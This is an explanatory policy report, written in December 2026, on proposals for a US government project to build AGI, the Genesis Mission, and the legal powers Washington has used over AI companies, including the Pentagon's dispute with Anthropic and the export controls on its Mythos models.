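Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to monitor the results of opening trade with China. Michael Kuiken, one of its members, explained in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that it usually holds six hearings a year, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat. The commission can advise Congress but cannot spend money or start a programme.

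On November 19, 2024, it published 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress should set up and pay for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI before anyone else. The commission named two specific steps:

1. Congress should give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies "and others".
2. Congress should direct the secretary of defense to give a DX rating, the highest priority in defence supply, to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem".

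A multiyear contract would help a company finance a data centre, because lenders could count on government payments beyond the current year's budget. The DX rating would deal with shortages. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, described its effects in *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, an article for his newsletter Hyperdimensional. The government would get priority for Nvidia's chips, capacity in existing data centres and electrical transformers, though it could not seize anyone's property. Ball thought this came close to central command over whatever resources the programme needed. But if the contractors were the companies that already hold most of the advance orders, the rating would partly just decide which of them got its chips first.

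The recommendation leaves out most of what Congress would need to write a law. It names no agency to run the programme and sets no budget, deadline or safety conditions. It also does not specify who would own the resulting models, whether rival companies would have to share their methods, or what the government would do with AGI. The phrase "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" could mean advanced chips or almost anything a data centre uses.

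The commission defined AGI as systems that would "surpass" the sharpest human minds in its executive summary, but used "usurp" in its online list of *Recommendations*. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, also quoted "usurp" at the time. Ball took that verb as a hint that someone had inserted the passage late. As far as he could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared nowhere else in the report of nearly 800 pages, although one chapter covers Chinese and American AI at length. He guessed that some commissioners were raising the idea to see how people would react.

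Kuiken's later remarks fit that guess fairly well. In February 2025 he told Axios that he had "put this idea on the table" with his colleagues. All 12 members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission approved the report and agreed that the proposal was one of its ten most important recommendations. But the commission did not derive it from its own findings, which put the United States ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models.

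### How commissioners defended it

Axios asked Kuiken and Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, what the project would involve. Kuiken answered that it had to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had also relied on contracts with industry. They had, but Groves decided what the wartime contractors would build, and the government owned the plants and the product. The commission did not settle who would decide what to build for AGI, or who would own the facilities and the result.

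Kuiken argued that the United States should hurry because it should always expect China to be further ahead than it looks, and should not wait for its intelligence agencies to confirm this. The argument was easy to believe because he made it soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised American investors with a strong, cheap model. But the same reasoning would justify a crash programme in any technology at any time, and it gives Congress no basis for deciding how much to spend.

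Asked whether people might lose control of AGI, Kuiken said there were risks to confront along the way, but that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. Schriver did not think the administration was "completely allergic to regulations" and worried more about complacency. Neither described a point at which the programme should slow down or stop.

Ball had asked in November whether AGI resembles a weapon at all. He observed that electricity and computers transformed warfare but nobody thinks of them as weapons, and that a Manhattan Project for electricity would have been strange. Many of the military uses that the commission discussed, such as autonomous drones and better target recognition, probably do not depend on giant general-purpose models. He also asked who would choose between the companies' different technical approaches, whether their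 many foreign employees could take part, and whether the public would get to use the result. The government would have been asking Google, which owned more AI computing power than any other company, to help lead a national effort while it was trying to break the company up.

Ball questioned whether anyone would need data centres costing $100 billion, and he expected the next generation of large models to disappoint. Companies have since spent several times that sum on data centres each year and found customers for much of the capacity. This weakens his technical objection, but it also weakens the case for public money, because investors funded the data centres without a federal programme.

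In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, sent Trump's advisers a *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team* on AGI. It proposed "moonshot" programmes modelled on successes like the Manhattan Project, supported by teams of technology strategists. SCSP seems to have had a smaller budget in mind than Aschenbrenner's trillions, since it described its funding plans as conservative and its measures as cost-effective.

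### What the commission has asked for since

The commission has not made an AGI programme its leading request again. In November 2025 its first priority was a new federal body to bring together the tools of economic statecraft, such as sanctions and export controls, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. It also asked for another large technology programme, this time mainly for quantum computing and related fields. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes a passage from the report that describes the power of whoever leads in quantum technology and adds "and artificial intelligence" in brackets.

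By 2026 the two people who had defended the AGI proposal in public were running the commission, Schriver as chair and Kuiken as vice chair. In August, however, Kuiken told Reuters that the commission's most important recommendation was a national strategy for data, as reported in Chinese by Guancha's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026). He was speaking about a new study of how China collects industrial data and supplies it to its companies.

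The *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on November 18, has one chapter on data and another on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarises its 30 recommendations and mentions no AGI programme. The commission wanted independent security reviews before Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are used in critical infrastructure and other sensitive settings. It also wanted companies that sell advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales would not take manufacturing capacity that American buyers need. Like the DX rating, this certification would give American AI developers priority when chips are scarce, but only over Chinese customers, so they would still compete with one another.

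### Gladstone AI's plan

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI spent a year studying how a national project could work, and interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers, former intelligence officers and special forces operators. Their report, *America’s Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), starts from the claim that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. If so, the United States has no lead to protect, and the Chinese government might learn of an American company's breakthrough before the Pentagon does, because American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies.

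Harris and Harris therefore propose that the United States first delay China's progress and secure its own research against theft, and only then push on towards a superintelligence it could control. They think speeding up first would help China at least as much as the United States.

Security on this scale would be expensive and slow to build. The proposal calls for new data centres far from cities, staff who have passed background checks, and much stricter control over components, some of which only Chinese firms make. Servers would have to stand well away from the outer walls, because a spy with the right equipment can work out what a computer is doing from its electromagnetic emissions. Several teams have looked into upgrading existing data centres to this standard and have tentatively concluded that it cannot be done.

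Protection against sabotage matters as much as protection against theft. If a rival cannot steal a model from a well-guarded site but can knock out the site's power, the project must stop or move its work to a less secure building, where theft is easier. Harris and Harris describe an attack costing about $20,000 that could disable a facility worth billions for six months. They say a few hundred thousand dollars of work would prevent it. They also argue that defence alone would fail, so the project would need to disrupt Chinese AI efforts from its first day. They accept that this could lead to escalation.

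The Department of Energy would oversee the project because it has experience with supercomputers, nuclear security and large infrastructure. AI companies would run the research, while officials oversaw security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command. Most of the energy and security specialists whom Harris and Harris interviewed, including people inside the government, doubted that an agency could manage such fast-moving work from day to day.

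Investors would pay for most of the project. Large cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, nearly 20% of the federal government's discretionary budget, and a secure project would cost even more. Harris and Harris suggest letting investors share the profits from any model that the project can safely sell. The government would pay for security and for research on controlling AI, which the market does not reward enough. The funding problem has since grown, with the five biggest spenders planning to spend nearly $800 billion in 2026, more than 40% of that same budget.

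Aschenbrenner expected a frightening demonstration to set off the project. Gladstone's Harris and Harris agree that Congress might fund one after such a shock, but think it would then be too late to build the secure facilities. In April 2025 they wanted construction to begin within months on a data centre drawing at least a gigawatt, and warned that AI might automate most software engineering in under a year.

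Much of Harris and Harris's evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and they blacked out parts of the published text, so outsiders cannot judge how badly spies have compromised each company. Some thefts are known, including one by a Google engineer who passed AI secrets to Chinese firms. But even if the whole diagnosis is right, it is a more direct argument for better security than for a national project. Harris and Harris themselves say that the existing companies need excellent security whether or not the government starts such a project.

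### Is a national project inevitable?

Gideon Futerman, who researches catastrophic risks, disputed Aschenbrenner's forecast within weeks in the essay *Against Aschenbrenner* (July 2024). He argued that when an influential writer tells officials that AI is a contest between nations and that a state project is bound to come, both become more likely. Futerman drew on research by the political scientist Nathan Alexander Sears, who found that governments tend to fail at tackling dangers to all of humanity once they treat them mainly as matters of national security. On this view, Washington can still choose to treat AI as a shared danger, which could lead to a different outcome, such as an international moratorium.

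The forecast may still be right, even if making it influences events. But the precedents are weaker than they look, because Aschenbrenner chose two emergencies in which the government eventually acted on a huge scale. A fair test would also count emergencies in which it did little. Covid does not show much about ownership either. Congress paid for hundreds of millions of vaccine doses, but competing companies, including Pfizer and Moderna, developed the vaccines and stayed separate.

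The path he describes also has several steps. Experts must agree that AGI is near. Something must then alarm officials, who must conclude that regulation and ordinary contracts are not enough, and they must finally succeed in bringing rival companies together. If each step had an 80% chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of all four would be:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%

The 80% is only an illustration, and a national project could also come about in other ways, such as through a war over Taiwan or the rescue of a bankrupt AI company. But a person can find every step likely and still think the whole sequence will probably fail.

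Aschenbrenner's best point is that the government would surely step in if a company announced tomorrow that it had superintelligence. Most people he asked agreed. But stepping in could mean many things, such as posting guards at the data centres, forbidding the company to release the model, or buying exclusive use of it. He counts "some form" of government project as fulfilling his prediction, which makes the prediction more likely to come true but less informative.

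### The forecast and the recommendation in December 2026

The period in which Aschenbrenner predicted these events has only just begun and runs to the end of 2028, so it is too early to say that he was wrong. None of them has happened yet. The leading companies still compete, and their researchers have not moved to a common secure site. *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (April 2026), by economists at the White House, lists the organisations that aim to build AGI or superintelligence as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google. The Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's large AI programme, applies AI to scientific research and leaves building AGI to companies.

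The government could be planning a secret project, but it would struggle to hide the construction. Everyone Harris and Harris asked, from intelligence officials to energy specialists, agreed that the project's electricity use would reveal it.

His forecasts about money were more accurate than his forecasts about politics. By their most recent published figures, Anthropic and OpenAI alone had combined annualized revenue of roughly $90 billion, close to the AI revenue he expected by now. Total investment is also heading toward the trillions he predicted, but it is coming from shareholders and lenders instead of Congress. Private funding removes one reason for a state project, but not the concerns about theft and control that he considered more important. He expected officials to raise the question of a state project around 2026 or 2027. The commission raised it earlier, in November 2024, but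 later gave it less priority.

There is no public sign that Congress has acted on the recommendation. Commissioners told Axios in February 2025 that they would keep taking it to lawmakers, but no law has set up or funded a programme to acquire AGI. In the annual defence act of December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to form a committee to prepare policy on very advanced AI, including AGI. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described a bill that would promote the use of American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The bill would encourage companies to give some of their models away, whereas Aschenbrenner and Gladstone wanted access to the most advanced models tightly restricted.

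## What AI programme has the US government set up itself?

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing to a federal Manhattan Project for AI. President Trump created it by executive order on November 24, 2025, a year after the commission made its recommendation. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy, which grew out of the wartime project, is in charge. But the Genesis Mission uses AI for science and engineering and does not try to build AGI, and most of its money comes from existing budgets.

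### Shared computers, data and AI agents

The department's 17 national laboratories have some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and federal agencies have been collecting scientific data for decades. The order requires the department to join these in one system, the American Science and Security Platform, and to add AI models and agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision). Scientists should also be able to run robotic laboratories through the platform. One of the mission's goals is to design materials with chosen properties, and for that the parts would work together roughly like this:

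1. A model that has learned from earlier experiments proposes compounds that may have the right properties.
2. A supercomputer simulates them and eliminates the least promising.
3. A robotic laboratory makes and tests the rest.
4. An agent adds the results to the data and plans the next round.

The energy secretary, Chris Wright, is responsible for building the platform. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, coordinates the other agencies. The order gave the department 270 days, until August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one problem. The mission's first AI supercomputer, Lux at Oak Ridge, came online in less than a year, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026).

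The department wants to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, but there is no agreed way to measure either. Gil's other targets are easier to check. Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists reliable quantum computers by 2028, commercially viable fusion power plants in the 2030s, and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within ten years.

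In February 2026 the department published 26 "challenges" for the mission to work on, including making nuclear reactors cheaper, forecasting water supply better, producing nuclear weapons faster and digitising old nuclear records. IFP, a Washington think tank, objected in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* that "The Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26." It wanted the department to pick a handful of challenges with measurable results, so that Congress could tell whether the programme was working. Some challenges already have measurable targets, such as building reactors at least twice as fast and cutting their operating costs by more than half. By November 2026 the department had increased the number of challenges to 33.

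### What the companies have promised

At least 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, have signed memorandums of understanding with the department. Such memorandums usually record a plan to cooperate and don't oblige anyone to spend a particular sum. IFP reports that members of the mission's consortium are expected to contribute computing power, the use of AI models, expertise or other help in kind. In return they get access to the department's data, staff and facilities. Under the order, the department will write the rules on who owns inventions from joint work.

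By July 2026 the consortium had 41 companies, nonprofits and foundations, which had promised support worth more than $800 million, according to the Department of Energy (2026). This support included money, computing credits, cloud services and access to models. IBM, for example, offered up to $50 million worth of time on its quantum computers over five years. The department put the total at $2.5 billion in November. These figures are hard to compare with cash, because a company that values its own credits at list price can promise a large sum while spending much less.

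The partners remain competitors. Nothing the department has announced would make OpenAI and Anthropic pool their chips, share their model weights or take orders from Gil about what to build next. The partnership is much looser than the merger Aschenbrenner expected.

### The first awards

In March 2026 the department offered $293 million for research on 21 of the challenges. It received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, and on July 22 it announced that it had chosen 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. An even split would give each project about $1 million, but the largest, a three-year nuclear energy project, is to get $60 million. The department selected the projects for negotiation and kept the right to withdraw any of them, according to *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*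 (2026).

On the same day Kratsios announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments, which is the total that more than 15 agencies plan to contribute, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Skinner, writing for the innovation policy group SSTI, wrongly reported that the 278 projects would share up to that amount. The Pentagon's share is over $200 million for the 2026 financial year and over $1.3 billion for 2027, according to GovConWire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*. The National Science Foundation's share includes $380 million for 20 automated laboratories.

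More awards followed on October 8, when the White House announced what it called the most ambitious set of science initiatives this century. Graham (2026) reported in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* that the Energy Department's part included $159 million for larger Genesis projects and $96 million for early-career researchers. The department also started a graduate fellowship and an effort to build quantum computers that can correct their own errors. The October awards brought the mission's first-year total to 297 projects, largely completing a round already under way.

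### How much of the money is new?

The sums in the table overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice.

| Sum | What it is for | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $320 million (December 2025) | AI models, robotics and automated laboratories, largely at national laboratories | Mostly the Energy Department's regular budget |
| $293 million (March 2026) | The first competition for research projects | Mostly the same budget |
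| Over $5 billion (July 2026) | Contributions from more than 15 agencies | Agency budgets, including 2027 money that Congress has not yet approved |
| $2.5 billion (by November 2026) | AI tools and computing | Companies and other partners |
| $1.2 billion (requested for 2027) | AI supercomputers and quantum computing | Unspent money for hydrogen projects |

IFP found that most of the department's early Genesis funding came out of its ordinary appropriations, partly from work its Office of Science was already funding. The clearest addition came from Trump's tax and spending law, which Congress passed in July 2025, more than four months before the Genesis Mission began. The law gave the department $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for its nuclear weapons agency.

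Gil has denied reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). But the Office of Science's budget barely grew, from $8.24 billion in 2025 to $8.25 billion in 2026 (House Science Committee, *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, 2026), so new awards must either displace other work or relabel work that would have happened anyway. Only displacement would take money away from other scientists, and it is hard to tell from the totals how much of each has happened.

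For 2027 the White House proposed to cut the Office of Science's budget by 13%, to $7.14 billion, and to cut its biological and environmental research by more than half. It did not request money for the Genesis Mission by name, but it asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of AI and Quantum, which would coordinate the mission and support three supercomputers, Lux, Equinox and Solstice. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports that this money would be redirected from hydrogen funds that Congress approved under Joe Biden.

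The House Appropriations Committee's bill would give the Office of Science about $8.5 billion, including support for Genesis, but nothing for the new Office of AI and Quantum. It also leaves out the transfer of infrastructure money, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *House Appropriations Committee Passes FY2027 Dept of Energy Funding Bill*. The American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026) noted that the committee supports the mission but has asked the department for more detail about its costs.

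The Senate's appropriators released their own bill on November 12. Most civilian research accounts in the Senate bills stay close to their 2026 levels, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The two chambers had not agreed on final figures by early December, and the government was running on a temporary funding law that expires on December 11. The Pentagon's 2027 share, over a quarter of the $5 billion, depends on the outcome.

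Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under Biden, warned that cuts elsewhere could undo the Genesis Mission's gains. In Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, he argues that Genesis should be one part of federal research and cannot replace the work of other science agencies. An AI system for biology, for instance, needs data that often comes from the kind of research the White House wants to cut.

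### How it compares with the original

The Genesis Mission is smaller than the Manhattan Project or Apollo, although McKenzie (2025) reported at the launch that administration officials compared it with both in scale as well as ambition. Even if agencies spent the whole $5 billion in a single year, that would be less than 0.02% of GDP, about one twenty-fifth of the Manhattan Project's peak share, and some of the commitments stretch over several years.

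The gap with the companies is even wider. Alphabet alone invested ten times the federal commitments in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it spends as much as the Office of Science's yearly budget in about two weeks. Gil has often pointed out that the government lacks AI supercomputers.

The Genesis Mission shares some features with the Manhattan Project. The president ordered it, one department leads it, and it pools federal data and machines that used to be separate. But Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, could choose a method, order a factory and get copper ahead of other buyers. Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, runs competitions for grants, and the president's order gives him no priority over other buyers of chips or power equipment. Almost everything in the order also depends on how much money Congress provides.

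Most of the work is public, although the order requires the department to vet users and protect classified data. In June 2026 Japan became the first foreign participant through a $1 billion partnership. The order refers to a race for "global technology dominance" but doesn't name an opponent.

### AGI or science?

The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes Genesis as the country's flagship "SI-for-Science" initiative, though some official language suggests a grander aim. The order promises "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", and the website's home page says that "America is in a race for Super Intelligence". However, the government has used "Super Intelligence" to mean only AI since the renaming order.

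The challenges are better evidence because they determine what researchers are paid to do. None of them involves building a system that matches people across cognitive work. The order calls for models for particular scientific fields, while companies supply the general-purpose models. Gil's measures of success include new frontier models, by which he means models tailored to science, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026).

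For now, the Department of Energy intends its supercomputers for scientists, but a later president could turn one over to AGI research. Nvidia and Argonne National Laboratory plan to give Solstice 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each more than twice as fast for training as the H100. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, that is enough to train a model of Grok 3's size in about two months. The AI companies already have much larger clusters.

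Genesis may still bring AGI slightly closer. Its partners will learn how their agents perform on real laboratory work, and may gain access to data that rivals abroad do not have. Two of its challenges are to design better chips and to improve data centres. These side benefits are modest compared with what the companies themselves spend on the same problems. On the evidence so far, Genesis is a programme for using AI in science, closer to an expansion of the national laboratories' existing work than to the project the commission proposed. The Biden administration had planned a similar programme under another name, but it never got beyond planning.

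### Help for private data centres

Wright was comparing AI to the Manhattan Project well before Genesis. On a visit to Oak Ridge in February 2025 with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, he said the country was at the start of "Manhattan Project 2". He meant a race that American companies would run with the government's help, and most of the administration's AI policy fits that description.

The US government's main statement of its AI policy is America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025 together with three executive orders. According to CIO Dive, they aim to cut regulation and speed up the construction of AI infrastructure. The plan also promised better scientific datasets, which became part of the Genesis Mission. The plan did not propose that the government build AGI itself.

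One of the orders speeds up federal permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and directs agencies to offer federal land for them. The Energy Department chose four of its sites that month: Oak Ridge, Idaho National Laboratory, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Private developers would build and pay for the data centres and power plants there. Biden had ordered a similar use of federal land in January 2025, so presidents from both parties have supported the idea.

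Federal land is most useful for data centres where a site already has power lines, security and room for a power station. But most data centres are on private land, where local governments and utilities control many of the slowest steps. The federal government can shorten environmental reviews, but it cannot reduce the time developers wait for electrical transformers.

The government also rents computing power from the companies it is helping. On the day Trump signed the Genesis order, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for its federal customers, with construction to start in 2026. The new data centres, which Amazon would own, would add almost 1.3 gigawatts of capacity and give agencies access to Anthropic's Claude as well as Amazon's and Nvidia's chips. The investment would be up to ten times what federal agencies committed to Genesis the following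 July.

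## How much control does the US government have over AI companies?

In 2026 the Trump administration barred Anthropic's models from the Pentagon's systems, forced the company to withdraw two of them from the market for 19 days, and persuaded OpenAI to limit a launch. It relied on laws that Congress had written for sensitive exports and untrustworthy suppliers, or on no law. These laws let officials block a product or exclude a company, but not take a company over, merge it with its rivals or decide what it researches, all of which a national project might require.

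### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that military orders would come ahead of civilian ones. Its best-known power lets officials rate orders by priority. A supplier must fill an order rated "DO" before unrated orders, and one rated "DX" before DO orders as well. Ratings pass down the supply chain, so a company with a rated contract for a data centre puts the same rating on its own orders for transformers and cables. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. The act also protects suppliers from lawsuits by the customers they keep waiting.

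A rated order could make a frontier company serve the Pentagon first when computing power is short. It is less clear whether the order could also make the company change its product, and no court has settled the question. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may normally refuse a rated order for something it does not sell, or an order from a buyer who rejects its usual terms of sale. An AI company could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, and that a model retrained without safeguards would be a new product. The government could reply that it wants the same model with fewer conditions.

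The power of allocation is stronger. It lets the president divide a scarce material or service among its users, so he could reserve part of the country's AI chips or cloud capacity for defence. To control a civilian market this way, he must find that the product is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. Presidents have rarely used this power since the Korean War, although the government used it in 2020 to keep masks and medical gloves in the country.

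Other parts of the act let the government pay companies to expand production, demand information from them, and protect rivals from antitrust law when they cooperate under government supervision. Joe Biden used the power to demand information in 2023, when he ordered companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. The antitrust protection might one day allow frontier companies to share chips or safety research without merging.

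The original act also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without a law authorising it. A president who wanted to nationalise Anthropic would therefore need a new law, and the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners. At the price of Anthropic's November share offering, this would cost about $1.5 trillion, most of what Congress allots to federal agencies in a year.

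### Export controls, contracts and secrecy

The Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before it sends a technology abroad or shares it with most foreigners inside the United States. It can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule. Export controls cannot force a company to build a model or hand one over, and formally they do not restrict American users. But a company that serves everyone through the same website and employs many foreigners may be unable to keep a model running if only Americans are allowed to access it.

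Companies have few ways to resist export controls. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the law that businesses normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. Companies could still argue that a control violates freedom of speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that requiring a license to export encryption code was unconstitutional, but the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before there was a decision. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) points out that it remains unclear whether model weights count as speech.

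As a customer, the government can set any lawful terms and buy elsewhere if a company refuses them. Two laws also let the Pentagon exclude a supplier it considers a security risk. A company can always refuse and lose the business, so the government's leverage depends on how much the business is worth and whether a competitor will accept the terms.

The government's weakest power over AI companies is its power to keep their research secret. Officials can classify information that the government owns or controls, including work that a contractor does for it, but not research that a company pays for itself. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, because the law treats some information about them as secret from the moment anyone produces it. Congress has passed no similar law for AI. The patent office can also order an inventor to keep an invention secret when a defence agency asks it to. In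 1978 the National Security Agency (NSA) obtained such an order against George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who wanted to patent a cipher device, but lifted it after protests. These orders mainly affect inventors who apply for patents, and a company can avoid applying by keeping a training method as a trade secret.

### Soft nationalisation

The research group Convergence Analysis argued in its 2024 report *Soft Nationalization* that the US government would not need a Manhattan Project to control AI. The group said the industry already had too much private money, too many people and too many commercial customers for the government to absorb it. Officials would instead respond to each new security worry with another control, such as a reporting duty, a security requirement or a restriction on sales. Full public ownership would be a last resort, and the companies would stay in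 private hands, but their freedom would shrink until regulation and nationalisation were hard to tell apart.

Aschenbrenner had predicted a few months earlier that a shock would lead to one merged project. Convergence Analysis expected gradual, limited steps that would mostly accumulate. The events of 2026, which began with a contract dispute, are the first real test of its forecast.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

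American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025, Pentagon officials asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but insisted on two, which barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic thought that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor block any use.

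In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the clause. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions on lawful use. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the Pentagon to use and the second that the Pentagon needed it.

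Amodei refused on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth's ban was potentially more damaging, because Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power, are also military contractors. In early March the Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude. Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act.

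OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the February announcements. This gave the Pentagon another supplier without compelling any company. Amodei told his staff that the safety terms OpenAI had accepted were "safety theater".

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for the company on August 27. She found that the administration had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law in that case covers adversaries who may sabotage a military system, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would do so. A day after Hegseth signed the designation, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had argued for it, was still emailing Amodei about contract language and wrote that they were "very close". Lin also ruled that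 Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, but she said the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI suppliers.

The Pentagon won the other case on September 25, when the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld Anthropic's exclusion by two votes to one under a 2018 procurement law with a broader definition of risk. As Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains, the majority reasoned that a supply chain risk includes the chance that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it fails to do something. The majority found that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude, and that its good intentions are irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it cannot turn off a model it has already delivered, but the judges replied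 that the Pentagon will need new versions, which Anthropic will also have trained.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", listed alongside "sabotage", refers to deception, and that Congress had not meant to cover a supplier that openly enforces its contract. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat."

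Her warning is hard to dismiss, because every frontier company trains its models to refuse some requests, and on the majority's reading the Pentagon might be able to exclude any of them. There is also a reasonable argument for the Pentagon's position. In Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute argues that a vendor creates uncertainty for the armed forces if it reserves control over lawful military uses of a product they depend on. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but it does not explain why the Pentagon tried to stop contractors from buying Claude for work unrelated to the military.

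The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the two rulings can both stand. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them, but it cannot cut Anthropic off from the rest of the economy. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Axios expected the government to appeal the California ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

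Anthropic told the court in California that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter alone, so it could probably have survived the loss of government work. A smaller company, or one that depended on military contracts, might have given in.

### The June order and the withdrawn models

In April 2026, while the lawsuits were under way, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected partners. Officials who had called Anthropic a security risk were soon discussing how their agencies could use Mythos. They also worried that criminals and foreign spies could use similar abilities to break into American systems.

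Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full. It told agencies to set up this process within 60 days:

1. The government develops secret tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
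3. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to any other outside partners.
4. Officials and the developer choose together which "trusted partners" get early access.

The order calls this process voluntary and states that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Trump could hardly have required licences by himself anyway. According to the legal journal Just Security, he would have needed an existing law that gave him the power or a new one from Congress, and courts would have blocked an attempt without either. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that under a voluntary scheme the government may not see a dangerous model if its developer declines to take part.

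Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used its existing authority to apply export controls to Mythos and to Fable, the version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models from Americans as well as foreigners, and they did not return until July 1.

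People who study AI policy disagreed about the motive. The administration cited security, but one critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that it was continuing its feud with Anthropic. OpenAI's next launch suggests that the feud was not the only reason. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned a public launch of its GPT-5.6 models, but at the government's request the company released them on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of review to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The government agreed to a broad release on July 8.

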